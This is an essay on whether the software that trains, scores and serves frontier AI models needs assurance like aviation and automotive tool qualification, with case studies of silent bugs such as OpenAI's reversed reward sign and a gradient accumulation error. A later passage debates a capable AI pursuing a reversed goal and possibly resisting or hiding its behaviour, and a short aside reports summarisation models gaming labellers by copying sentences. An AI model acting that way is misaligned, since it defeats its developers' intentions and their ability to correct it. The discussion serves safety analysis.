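# Whether frontier AI training and serving software needs assurance like tool qualification

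## Tool qualification and the software behind frontier models

Tool qualification is documented evidence that engineers can trust a software tool for a stated use when nobody otherwise fully checks its output. The practice comes from industries where a software fault can kill people. An aircraft maker may use one program to write part of its flight-control code, and a carmaker may use another to determine whether its braking software has passed its tests. In both cases the company has to justify relying on the program, because a fault in it could introduce or hide a fault in the product that no later check would catch.

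Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rely on software in a similar way when they build frontier models, the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models. Programs turn data into a model, score its behaviour, test it and deliver its answers, and most of what they produce is far too large for anyone to read. Should developers have to give the same kind of assurance for these programs? Supporters can argue that a fault in this software can change a model without any error message, and the flawed model then goes out to everyone who uses it. Opponents can reply that developers test the finished model anyway, and those tests should expose a harmful fault whichever program caused it.

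### From data to answer

A frontier model is a neural network. Its arithmetic is simple, and its behaviour depends almost entirely on its weights, a very large set of numbers that no human writes. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), which proposes a way to check neural networks inside larger safety-critical systems, treats the weights as at least as essential as the code that runs the network.

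In pretraining, the first stage, the training program feeds the model text, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program then computes a loss, a number that is higher when the model gave less probability to the token that came next. For every weight, the program works out which way a small change would lower the loss, and makes that change. This cycle repeats an enormous number of times across thousands of chips, which have to exchange and add up their partial results. A mistake in that addition, or in rounding, doesn't necessarily stop the run, and the loss may still fall, but by less than it should have.

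In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers or carries out tasks, and a reward pipeline of code, graders and reward models scores each attempt. A grader may be a short program that runs the model's code against tests. A reward model is a second neural network that predicts how a human rater would judge an answer. The training code adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely, so the model tends to do more of whatever scores well, whether or not anyone meant to reward it. All this software, along with the compilers, libraries and hardware it depends on, makes up the training stack.

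Developers evaluate the model during training and again before release. An evaluation harness gives the model test tasks, runs its answers and computes scores, which the company uses to help decide which version to keep and what safeguards to add. After release, the model runs on the serving stack, the software and hardware that generate its outputs and return them to users. The stack splits a request into tokens, then repeatedly has the model compute probabilities for the next token and picks one until the answer is complete. To save money, it also processes many requests together and often stores the weights at lower precision. A fault in the serving stack can give users worse answers even though the original weights are unchanged.

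A silent error is a fault that changes results without causing a crash or an error message. Silent errors can occur at every stage from pretraining to serving, which is why one might draw a comparison with tool qualification.

### Two questions about a tool

Safety engineers separate random hardware failures, which have physical causes such as wear, from systematic faults, which people introduce through bad specifications, coding errors or poor tests. *IEC 61508 – Why Tool Qualification* (EL-Sayed, 2024), a slide deck from the certification company UL Solutions, lists lack of confidence in development tools as one source of systematic faults. Engineers can calculate a hardware component's failure rate from data on its parts, but they can't do this for a compiler, so the standards call for an argument about how the team uses the compiler.

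That argument depends on whether the tool could insert an error into the product or miss one already there, and whether a later step would catch it. The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a joint user group of the bodies that publish aviation's software standards, gives a similar rule in its 2020 paper *Tool Qualification Impacts*. A team must qualify a tool when it uses the tool to eliminate, reduce or automate a process the standard requires, without verifying the output independently of the tool.

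A tool is therefore qualified for a particular use. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) places full responsibility for qualification on the tool's user and ties the result to one specific application. The vendor can help by supplying a qualification kit, which may contain requirements, test reports and a list of error messages, but the user remains responsible. Under that rule, an AI company that trains models with an open-source library such as PyTorch would itself have to qualify the library, for the functions it uses and the way it uses them.

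### The automotive scheme: ISO 26262

Part 8 of ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, deals with software tools. In *ISO 26262 – Tool Chain Analysis Reduces Tool Qualification Costs*, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues describe the standard's procedure as evaluating every tool, then qualifying the ones that need it.

The evaluation starts with tool impact. A tool gets TI1 if there is no possibility that an error in it could inject a fault into the safety-related product or let one pass undetected. It gets TI2 if there is such a possibility, or if the team cannot tell. Next comes tool error detection. In the wording of Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials Ensuring Confidence in Your Software Tools*, TD1 means a high degree of confidence that the development process will prevent or detect a malfunction and the wrong output it produces, TD2 means a medium degree, and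 TD3 covers everything else. The two grades together fix a tool confidence level, as the manual page Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification* shows:

| Tool impact | Error detection | Confidence level | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | any | TCL1 | none |
| TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 | none |
| TI2 | TD2 | TCL2 | required |
| TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 | required |

A tool confidence level (TCL) is based on how much confidence a tool needs, not on how good the tool is, though the name misleads many newcomers. A poor tool can be rated TCL1 if the surrounding process catches its mistakes, and a tool that only looks for faults can be rated TCL3, the most demanding level. Reactive Systems, which sells the testing tool Reactis, studied the tool's possible malfunctions and rated its impact TI2 in every use. For most uses the company found at least one error with a detection grade of TD3, so Reactis is generally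 rated TCL3.

For tools at TCL2 or TCL3, the standard accepts four methods, which EL-Sayed lists as increased confidence from use, evaluation of the tool's development process, validation of the tool, and development of the tool under a safety standard. The work required depends on the confidence level and on how safety-critical the product is. Validation means testing the tool against its own requirements, and it can be fairly modest. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) reports qualifying an existing tool this way. The tool was tested as a black box on a subset of cases, which the paper argues was enough because the aim was to show the tool's accuracy.

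Software that runs all day on thousands of machines can quickly accumulate the hours needed for confidence from use. If a program fails on average once every T hours, the chance that it fails at least once in t hours is 1 − e^(−t/T). EL-Sayed takes T as one million hours for the lowest of the four safety integrity levels in industrial safety. Being 95% sure that a program meets that target requires about three million hours without a failure, and being 99% sure requires about 4.6 million. The next level up requires ten times as many hours. A cluster of ten thousand machines would collect three million machine-hours in under two weeks. But an hour without failure counts only if somebody would have noticed a failure, and silent errors go unnoticed. A new version of the tool also weakens the record, because the hours were collected on the old one.

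### The aviation scheme: DO-178C and DO-330

DO-178C is the main standard for software on board civil aircraft. It assigns each piece of software a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. It also sets out three criteria for tools whose output nobody verifies. Criterion 1 covers a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software and which could therefore insert an error. Criteria 2 and 3 cover tools that could only fail to detect an error, and they differ in what the team does with the result.

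Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains the difference between criteria 2 and 3. A code checker falls under criterion 3 if the team uses it only to confirm that the source follows the coding standard. An analyser that looks for numerical overflow in the source falls under criterion 2 if the team also uses its clean report to justify dropping some of the tests for overflow in the running program. The team is then claiming credit beyond what the tool checked. Pothon argues that this amounts to removing one of the successive verification filters that aviation relies on. For the most critical software, criterion 2 has stricter requirements than criterion 3.

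The criterion and the software level together give one of five tool qualification levels, TQL-1 being the strictest. The mapping appears in EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), guidance from the European Union's aviation safety regulator:

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
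| Criterion 2: could miss an error, and justifies dropping other checks | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A companion document, DO-330, lists what each level requires. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a TQL-1 tool must meet 76 objectives and a TQL-5 tool only 14, and most tools are TQL-5. At that level, the team must show that the tool does what the team needs in the environment where it will run, but does not have to provide evidence about how it was developed. Pothon notes that TQL-4 also requires a description of every function in the tool, more detail about its architecture, and a check that the tool complies with its requirements.

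Slotosch and colleagues point out that DO-178C, unlike the automotive scheme, sets a tool's level without considering the chance of catching its errors elsewhere. This is consistent with the Forum's rule, because verification of the output determines whether a team must qualify the tool at all. If it must, the level depends on the criterion and the software, and a partial check afterwards does not lower it. In ISO 26262, by contrast, medium confidence in detection moves a tool from TCL3 to TCL2.

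IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has three classes: T1 for tools whose output cannot contribute to the safety-related program, T2 for test and verification tools that could miss a defect, and T3 for tools such as compilers whose output does contribute. Unlike the other standards, its second edition classes each tool in isolation and, as Slotosch and colleagues read it, leaves no way to avoid qualification for T3 tools. The third edition, as EL-Sayed outlined it in 2024, is closer to the carmakers' standard. It keeps similar classes and adds a grade for error detection. A code-generating tool used in the most critical work would need only the lowest of four usage levels if its errors can be detected from its direct inputs and outputs, but the highest if no means of detection applies.

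### A compiler with and without its tests

Suppose an engineer writes a routine in C that limits the braking force in a car, and an optimising compiler translates it into machine code. The compiler has a bug that, under certain settings, removes the line that keeps the requested force below a maximum, so the machine code is wrong even though the source code is correct.

In the first version of the story, the team tests the compiled routine thoroughly. It runs the machine code on the target processor with inputs on both sides of the limit and compares each result with a reference value from the requirements. One result is a force above the maximum the requirements allow, so the team finds the bug. The compiler could insert an error, so its impact is TI2, but the process would very probably catch the error, so detection is TD1. Together these give TCL1, which requires no qualification. The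 result is the same in aviation, where the Forum for Aeronautical Software names the compiler as a tool that typical projects leave unqualified because testing the application verifies the compiler's output.

For level A software, DO-178C sets an exact standard for thorough testing, called modified condition/decision coverage. *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (Zaeske, Albini and colleagues, 2024) explains it in detail. Suppose a routine acts if the pedal is down and the speed is above zero. The tests must make each condition both true and false, make the whole decision come out both ways, and show that changing either condition while the other stays fixed can change the outcome. A team that meets this requirement knows how much of the program's logic its tests have exercised.

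In the second version, the team is short of time. It reviews the source code, finds it correct, drops the tests on the compiled routine and ships. The compiler still has the same bug. Its impact is still TI2, but nothing now checks its output before release, so detection falls to TD3 and the compiler needs qualification at TCL3. If the routine had been level A aircraft software, the compiler would have come under criterion 1 and had to meet all 76 objectives of TQL-1.

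The tests for a routine are themselves a program, which the team probably compiles with the same compiler as the routine. Slotosch and colleagues point out that a compiler defect affecting the test code can let a fault in the product go undetected. They recommend repeating the tests at least once before release with a different compiler and a different coverage tool, after checking that the two compilers do not share a component, such as a commercial parser, that could give both the same bug.

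Such rearrangements can replace much of the qualification work. Slotosch and colleagues examined a real automotive tool chain of 37 tools, 11 of which were rated TCL2 or TCL3. After they added checks, many as simple as having someone read the log of compiler calls for wrong settings, only one tool still needed qualification. Most of them worked at Validas, a company that develops software for this kind of analysis, so they had an interest in a good result, though the logic does not depend on that interest.

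A team that cannot test the output well enough can seek assurance about the tool instead. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a control platform for nuclear plants that uses CompCert, a compiler with a mathematical proof that its transformations preserve the meaning of the program. Proof-checking software rechecks the proof whenever someone builds the compiler from source. The proof depends on trusted components that it does not cover, and the platform's developers avoid compiler extensions that have no proof. In a variant that takes less work, a complicated verification tool writes out a proof of each result and a separate program checks the proof. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017), a study for NASA, investigated whether a team could qualify the checker instead of the tool.

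### The argument from later testing

Most of the software behind a frontier model can be classified with the same two questions. Training code and the reward pipeline could put an error into the weights, which makes them TI2 in a car, criterion 1 in an aircraft and T3 under IEC 61508. The main risk with an evaluation harness is that it misses an error. The serving stack fits these categories least well because it is hardly a tool. It runs whenever the product runs, and an aviation authority would presumably treat it as part of the product and apply DO-178C to it directly.

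Training software has a precedent in carmaking. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) applies the tool rules to machine-learning frameworks, the libraries engineers use to define and train networks. It warns that other means are unlikely to detect the errors these frameworks introduce, so a project may end up with several complex tools at TCL2 or TCL3. Its example project tests the final models extensively and uses two frameworks with different internal designs, PyTorch and TensorFlow, an approach similar to using a second compiler.

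A frontier developer can argue that its training stack needs no qualification by the logic of ISO 26262 and DO-178C, which excuse a tool whose errors a later step would catch. The developer tests the finished model, with the same weights that users will get. On this view, any fault in the training stack that matters will make the model perform worse or behave strangely, and a fault that never affects behaviour does no harm. The training stack is then like the compiler in the first version of the story, and qualifying it would add cost without adding safety. The developer can add that qualification shows only that a tool meets its requirements, so a reward pipeline that correctly computes a badly chosen reward would pass, while tests of the model's behaviour might reveal the problem.

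*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) moves training out of the software life cycle governed by DO-178C, the aviation software standard. The trained network enters that life cycle as a finished design, programmers implement it, and testers check the implementation against requirements written in ordinary language. Under these assumptions, the paper finds that a network can meet every applicable objective. The claim covers only networks that do not keep learning in use, and only level D, the lowest level at which DO-178C sets objectives. Higher levels require engineers to trace the design to requirements in more detail, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a function of the network.

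The strength of the argument depends on how well tests can detect errors. The engineer with the braking routine had a reference value for every input, whereas no specification exists for the correct weights of a language model. She could also measure how much of the code her tests covered. The usual coverage measures reveal little about neural networks, because the code is a short run of arithmetic that every input passes through. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single randomly chosen test input executed 100% of the code. Formal proof is also impractical at this scale, which leaves testing on a sample of tasks. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that researchers formally verified safety properties of a small network for aircraft collision avoidance, but the underlying problem is NP-complete, and the method becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons.

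The argument also relies more heavily on the evaluation harness. If its scores are the reason for leaving the training stack unqualified, the developer is using a verification tool to justify dropping checks elsewhere, which is close to what aviation calls criterion 2. Testing the weights on the developer's own machines covers the serving stack only if the test runs through the same software that users will reach. A defender of the argument can accept both points and still hold that running a good harness on the real serving path is cheaper than qualifying everything upstream of it.

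Documented cases offer some evidence on whether tests of the finished model catch the faults that matter. Between 2019 and 2026, developers and outside researchers described real faults in training, reward, evaluation and serving software, and often reported how the faults were found.

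## The reversed reward sign in OpenAI's 2019 fine-tuning code

In 2019 a bug in OpenAI's training code reversed the sign of a reward, and a language model being trained to write cheerful prose learned to write only sexually explicit text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the incident in one paragraph near the end. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), contains almost the same paragraph.

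The team wanted to train a language model on qualities that people can judge but no program can compute. It started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights, which OpenAI had pretrained on web pages. In one task, the model had to continue a passage from a book in a "positive and happy" way. Labellers hired through the data company Scale AI saw four continuations at a time and picked the best. The team trained a reward model on these choices, then used reinforcement learning to adjust GPT-2 to write continuations that the reward model scored highly. When this worked, labellers preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time.

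In some runs, the team collected all the labels before training. In others, labellers kept judging new output during training, and the program retrained the reward model on their answers 19 times. The run that went wrong was presumably one of these, because Ziegler and colleagues write that a labeller could have stopped it.

A refactor, a reorganisation of code that should leave its behaviour unchanged, introduced the bug. Labellers were told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so with the reward sign reversed, the model quickly learned to write only such text, even when it started from an innocent passage. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after the run had finished.

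### The reward and its penalty

For a passage x and a continuation y, the training program was supposed to maximise

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to the continuation, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original GPT-2 gives it. The second term penalizes drift from the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The log-ratio, averaged over text written by the model being trained, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models.

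Suppose that training has made a continuation 1,000 times as likely as it was under GPT-2. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9. In Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reproduces OpenAI's released code, β starts at 0.15, so the penalty is 0.15 × 6.9, or about 1.04. OpenAI scaled the reward model's scores to have a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's output. The change therefore increases the reward after the penalty only if the continuation scores about one standard deviation better than the alternatives.

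The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Without it, the language model produced meaningless strings that scored well, such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". The labellers judged the mood of a continuation, and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent. Training with such a penalty is still standard enough that RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* presents the formula as the canonical reward for language models.

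### Four combinations of signs

Either term can have the right sign or the wrong one, which gives four possible objectives:

| Reward model's score | Drift penalty | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | fluent text that labellers like |
| reversed | correct | fluent text that labellers dislike |
| correct | reversed | gibberish |
| reversed | reversed | gibberish |

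With a correct penalty, the best possible model's probability for each continuation is GPT-2's probability multiplied by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). Reversing the sign of the score r changes the factor to e^(−r/β). The model still starts from GPT-2's fluent English but favours the continuations that the reward model scores lowest.

A reversed penalty rewards the model for writing things that GPT-2 would almost never write. The model then maximizes its reward by putting all its probability on a single very unlikely string. Suppose GPT-2 gives each token of ordinary prose a probability of about 1 in 50, and each token of some nonsense string 1 in a million. Over the 24 tokens of a continuation, with β at 0.15, the reversed penalty adds about 36 points more to the nonsense string's reward than to the prose's. The reward model's scores usually differ by only a few points, so their sign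 barely matters.

The reported output was fluent and as bad as possible, which fits a reversed score with a correct penalty. Ziegler and colleagues write that the bug reversed both the reward and the penalty. Reversing the score and the penalty once each should have produced gibberish, so "the reward" in their paragraph probably means the whole of R, including the penalty. They also say that flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text, which is true only if the flip reverses the penalty too. If the bug first changed the penalty's sign inside R, giving r + β log(π/ρ), and then reversed the total, the result was −r − β log(π/ρ). The penalty was reversed twice and so ended up with the correct sign, while the score was reversed only once.

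*The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a 2024 video script by two people writing as Jai and Writer, gives the same reading. It suggests that someone deleted a single minus sign from code that both calculations used, but acknowledges that OpenAI never published the details. Nobody outside the company knows which lines changed, how long the faulty run lasted or what tests the code had. The form of the human feedback is also uncertain. The paper's final instructions ask labellers to choose the best of four continuations and never to choose an explicit one, whereas the paragraph on the bug mentions "very low ratings". An earlier version of the project asked for ratings from 1 to 10, so the incident may date from then.

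Sign errors are easy to make and to overlook. The formula for the reward model's loss in Ziegler and colleagues' paper lacks a minus sign, and a program that minimised it as printed would train the reward model to give the labellers' favourite the lowest score. The worked example in the Hugging Face guide adds the penalty to the score where the paper subtracts it. The guide's code closely reproduces OpenAI's learning curves, so the error is presumably only in the text.

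### Why the run continued

A reward with the wrong sign is still a valid number, so it would not have made the program crash. The quantity being maximised would have risen as in a normal run. The text stayed grammatical, and the KL divergence probably looked normal too, because the penalty was working. In some experiments the program also adjusted β automatically to hold the divergence at a target, which would still have worked. Monitoring the divergence can expose other faults. When Hugging Face rebuilt the code in PyTorch, a small difference in how PyTorch's optimiser computes its updates made the divergence spike, in one run to 17.5.

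The labellers made the problem worse by following their instructions, and more careful labelling would only have sped it up. Each time they marked explicit text as bad, the reward model became better at recognising it, and the reversed objective then rewarded the language model for writing more of it.

Some measurements would still have revealed the fault. The reward model's average score, before the code reversed its sign, must have been falling. Ziegler and colleagues also describe a regular check for runs with continuing feedback, in which labellers compare samples from the model in training with samples from the original. A model that writes only what labellers reject would lose nearly all of these comparisons. If the faulty run included this check, the results were available overnight, but nobody was awake to read them and no program was in place to act on them.

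Ziegler and colleagues propose letting any labeller stop a training run, an idea modelled on Toyota's Andon cord, which lets an assembly worker who sees a defect stop the production line. Labellers were probably the only people reading the model's output that night, and OpenAI says labels typically came back about 30 minutes after the model wrote a sample. A labeller could therefore have ended the run within an hour or so of the first bad batches.

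A cord that let labellers stop training would need clear rules. Most of the labellers were freelancers whose instructions treated explicit text as a routine reason for a low rating, and GPT-2 could produce some explicit text without any bug. Labellers would have good reason to stop an expensive run if all four continuations of a harmless passage were explicit several times in a row, but not because of one bad sample.

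### Tests for a reversed sign

The easiest check is a unit test, a short program that runs one piece of code on inputs with a known answer. The test could hold both models' probabilities fixed, raise the reward model's score from 0 to 1, and confirm that the total reward goes up. It could then hold the score fixed, make the continuation more likely under the trained model, and confirm that the total goes down. On the most likely reading of the bug, the first comparison would have failed, but the second would have passed because the penalty's two errors cancelled. A team that tested only the penalty would therefore have missed the bug.

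A unit test covers only the code it calls. PyTorch's *get_rewards_ppo*, a function in a later training library, is easy to test because it computes the rewards in one place from the scores, both models' log-probabilities and the penalty's strength. But if the sign were reversed elsewhere, for instance where the program turns rewards into weight changes, a test of this function would pass and the model would still learn the wrong thing.

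A short training run would cover more of the code. The team could label a few cheerful continuations as good and a few explicit ones as bad, train briefly, and check that the cheerful ones had become more likely. Ziegler and colleagues already had most of what they needed for this. To study their method, they had replaced the human labellers with a program that classified product reviews as positive or negative, and trained a smaller GPT-2 to write text that the program would classify as positive. Since they knew the true reward, they could plot whether it rose. Running the same experiment for a few minutes after each change to the code would very probably have exposed the reversal, provided the run executed the changed lines.

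The refactored code should have given the same results as the old code, so the old code could also have been used to check the new output, which is rarely possible for training software. An equivalence test would give both versions the same passages, continuations and model probabilities and compare the rewards. Hugging Face did something similar when it recorded data from OpenAI's original program and used the first two epochs of training as a reference for its own version.

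An automatic limit on human ratings could have stopped the run while everyone slept. Such a limit suits a system in which labellers score outputs out of ten, but OpenAI abandoned such scores partly because they drifted as labellers got used to the model's changing output. With comparisons, the program could stop when the trained model loses too often to the original. A set of fifty comparisons would be plenty, because if the two models were equally good and the comparisons independent, the trained one would win ten or fewer in only about one in 84,000 such sets.

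None of these checks requires formal tool qualification. The reward code would rate TI2 under ISO 26262, but this fault was almost certain to be detected. Anyone who read a few samples would have noticed it, and the researchers did notice it before they released anything. In that respect, the case supports the developers' argument that testing the finished model is enough, although the researchers still lost the computing time and labels used in the failed run.

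Qualification might have helped, because validating the reward code would have required the team to write down that a better human judgement must raise the reward, test this, and repeat the test after the refactor. But a team can do these things without the rest of the procedure. Qualification would not have helped with another problem in the same project, where the code worked as intended but the summarisation models learned to copy whole sentences because labellers liked the copies.

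### Whether such a bug would matter in a more capable system

The direct harm was small. A commenter on Jai and Writer's script said it amounted to some annoyed content moderators. But the incident alarmed some people who worry about far more capable AI. Most bugs make a system useless, whereas this one made it competently pursue the opposite of what people wanted. If someone reversed the goal of a system able to act on a large scale in the world, the outcome could be worse than if the system did not understand human wishes at all.

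The usual reply is that developers would notice and turn the system off, as OpenAI did, because a model trained from the start on a reversed goal would behave badly long before it could resist or hide its behaviour. One sceptic put the chance at under one in a million that such a system would kill everyone before anyone noticed. The reply assumes that abilities and goals develop together. The same sceptic thought a reversed sign more plausible in a system that already knew a great deal before its developers gave it a goal, but doubted that anyone would build AI that way.

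That assumption looks weaker given how developers train language models. GPT-2 could already write fluent English when OpenAI introduced the reward, and later models also acquire much of their knowledge in pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins. This doesn't make a hidden reversal likely, because the model's behaviour would still change early in reinforcement learning in a way that anyone reading its output could see. But a model that can use real computer systems while it trains might do damage before anyone reads that output.

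Others in the debate replied that a reversed sign is the wrong bug to worry about, because people already know to look for it and its effects are obvious. A model that answers a harmless story with pornography is easy to recognise as broken. If the refactor had instead made GPT-2 slightly worse at writing cheerful text, the researchers could have read its samples in the morning and found nothing wrong.

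## The gradient accumulation bug and errors without a known correct answer

In October 2024, programmers discovered that many popular libraries for training language models had been giving some tokens too much influence and others too little. The fault was in gradient accumulation, a method for saving memory. It caused no crashes, and the resulting models looked normal.

A training program updates the model's weights after each batch of texts, using the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Large batches make the updates steadier but may not fit in a chip's memory. With gradient accumulation, the program splits the batch into micro-batches, processes them one at a time, and adds up their gradients before updating the weights. The result should match an update on the whole batch. In *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability*,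 the Hugging Face developer muellerzr (2024) gives the example of four micro-batches of 8 texts, which should be exactly equivalent to one batch of 32.

### The average of two averages

The loss for a batch is the mean loss over its tokens. Suppose one micro-batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0, and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0. The true mean is (10 × 2.0 + 90 × 1.0) / 100, or 1.10. The faulty code averaged the two means as if the micro-batches were the same size, which gives (2.0 + 1.0) / 2, or 1.50.

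This would do little harm if the program only displayed the number. But the program also computes the gradient from this loss, so the mistake changes how much each token counts in the update:

| | Tokens | Mean loss | Each token's share, correct | Each token's share, faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short micro-batch | 10 | 2.0 | 1/100 | 1/20 |
| Long micro-batch | 90 | 1.0 | 1/100 | 1/180 |

With the faulty code, a token in the short micro-batch has nine times as much influence as a token in the long one.

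For any number of micro-batches, the size of the mistake is

faulty mean − true mean = −cov(m, L) / m̄

Here m is the number of tokens in a micro-batch, L is its mean loss, m̄ is the average of m, and cov is the covariance, which is negative when longer micro-batches tend to have lower losses. In the example the covariance is −20 and m̄ is 50, so the faulty mean is 0.40 too high. If all micro-batches have the same number of tokens, the covariance is zero and the fault disappears. Pretraining programs that cut text into blocks of equal length would therefore not have been affected, while fine-tuning on conversations, where replies vary a lot in length, was more exposed.

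*Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), a post by the fine-tuning software company Unsloth, gives a proof that the faulty loss is always higher than the correct one. The proof assumes that every text has the same total loss, so shorter texts have a higher loss per token. If the long micro-batch in the example had the higher loss per token, the faulty code would still give 1.50, below the true mean of 1.90.

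### Three years in use

Unsloth credits a researcher named Zhaofeng with finding the problem in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it in October 2024. Both noticed that the loss was higher with accumulation than without. Many people blamed rounding, but adding up the gradients at higher precision made no difference. Unsloth then trained with batches of 16 texts, split five different ways, and found that more splitting always raised the loss. When it removed the division by the number of tokens, all the loss curves matched, so the division had to be the cause.

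Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) confirms that the fault affected the Trainer, the standard training program in its Transformers library, and many other trainers. Each model's default loss function averaged over the tokens it received, which during accumulation came from only one micro-batch at a time. The corrected function adds up the losses and divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch. Hugging Face shipped a fix within 24 hours of Unsloth's report.

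The fix took longer to reach every model because Transformers has separate code for each one, and developers had to change them one by one. In January 2025, release notes from Unsloth (2025) listed Llama 3.2 Vision as a model where the fix had not been applied. In a forum thread, *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer*, a user of version 4.46.1 still got a much larger loss with accumulation on, and someone replied that the newest development version no longer multiplied the loss. Counting tokens also takes care, because a model never has to predict the first token of a text. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* now explains that the Trainer leaves such positions out.

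Whether qualification would have caught this bug depends on the method. Increased confidence from use, one of the four methods that ISO 26262 accepts, would have failed badly, because the faulty code had years of heavy use and almost none of its users would have known if it was wrong. Validation would have worked if the team had written down that accumulation must match full-batch training, which everyone already believed it did. The test needs two short runs and a comparison, and as with OpenAI's reversed reward sign, a team could do it without the rest of the procedure. But in this case nobody found the fault by testing a finished model. It is not publicly known whether frontier companies had the same mistake in their private code.

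### Whether it was a mistake at all

In a Hacker News thread about the post, also titled *Bugs in LLM Training*, one user called the old behaviour a feature, arguing that it gave every example equal weight, whereas the fix gives every token equal weight. Another replied that this isn't really a free choice, because maximising the probability of the training data requires counting every token equally.

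The first user has a point, since a developer might reasonably want a short answer to count as much as a long one. But the faulty code did this only when each micro-batch held a single text. Every token counted equally when a programmer trained on 16 texts at once, but splitting them into four micro-batches of four made each micro-batch count equally, however long its texts were. A setting meant to save memory therefore unintentionally changed what the model learned.

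Two correct runs with different random starting points will end with different weights, so there is no single right answer to check a run against. A run can still count as wrong if it departs from the written algorithm, fails an equivalence test, breaks a rule that holds for healthy runs, or produces a model that behaves badly. A run can fail one of these standards and meet the others.

### Checking against a formula or a second computation

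A written algorithm gives the strictest standard. If the algorithm averages the loss over all tokens, code that does otherwise is wrong even if the model turns out fine. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training software against the written algorithm. One check uses the framework's own intermediate values to recompute the loss and the weight update at high precision, then compares the results. It covers the division by tokens across micro-batches, so it should catch the accumulation bug in a single step. Where a tolerance might hide a fault, the system also puts a deliberate fault into a copy of the data, and the check passes only if it catches that fault.

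Some of the code can be checked by mathematical proof. Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) built TrainVerify, which checks that a plan for spreading the computation over many chips is equivalent to the model's specification. Neither approach helps if the specification is bad.

An equivalence test can detect an error without a known correct answer. If full-batch training and gradient accumulation disagree by more than rounding can explain, at least one of them is wrong. Engineers can also test a finished model this way, by comparing its outputs on different hosts. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026) compares two separately written training stacks. Of the 17 faults it reports, four showed up only because the stacks used different language runtimes. The fault that changed the model most was in how the code laid out the training text.

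Comparing two computations can miss a mistake they share. If both runs had used the same faulty accumulation with the same micro-batches, they would have agreed perfectly. Separately written programs can also fail together, as *Cross-Stack Validation* acknowledges. A new model may also have no independent implementation to compare with, which is why Wen and colleagues could not judge the layers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash this way.

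Training programs also use low-precision numbers to save time and memory, and *TTrace* (2025) explains that the resulting rounding errors are large enough to be hard to tell from bugs. Wen and colleagues measured the normal noise and set the limit at four times that level. In steps with no known defect, the error was at most 3.44 times the noise, and in the defective steps that failed, it was at least 4.35 times. The gap is fairly narrow, and a smaller defect could pass.

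### Rules inferred from healthy runs

In 2022 Hugging Face trained BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, on 384 GPUs for three and a half months. The software split most layers across several GPUs but kept a full copy of some small layers on each one. These copies were supposed to stay identical, but a bug in the DeepSpeed library limited the size of the gradient on the first GPU only, so they slowly drifted apart. The loss and accuracy looked normal. The developers noticed the problem after ten days, while investigating something else, and needed another nine days to merge the copies and limit the damage.

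A rule that the copies must be equal would have exposed the bug almost at once. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents TrainCheck, a program that infers such rules from runs of well-tested example code. It records calls to library functions and changes to the model, then tries out a few templates, such as "two variables always have the same value" or "one event always happens during another". For each candidate rule, TrainCheck collects cases where the rule held and cases where it didn't, and searches for a condition that separates them.

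For BLOOM-style training, the rule that weights match across GPUs failed 38 times for each time it held, because most layers were split. A program that kept only rules that are usually true would have discarded it, but TrainCheck found that it always holds for layers labeled as not split. TrainCheck drops any rule for which it can't find such a condition. The example runs can be small, and every rule in the evaluation came from runs with at most four GPUs and 100 iterations.

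Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck caught 18 of them within one training iteration. It missed the other two, a checkpoint that left out some weights and a program that stopped training early because it had miscounted its steps. In the BLOOM case, the fault began in the second iteration and TrainCheck reported it in the third. Detectors that monitored loss, accuracy and similar signals caught only two of the 20, both cases where the model had stopped learning. TrainCheck also helped find six previously unknown bugs.

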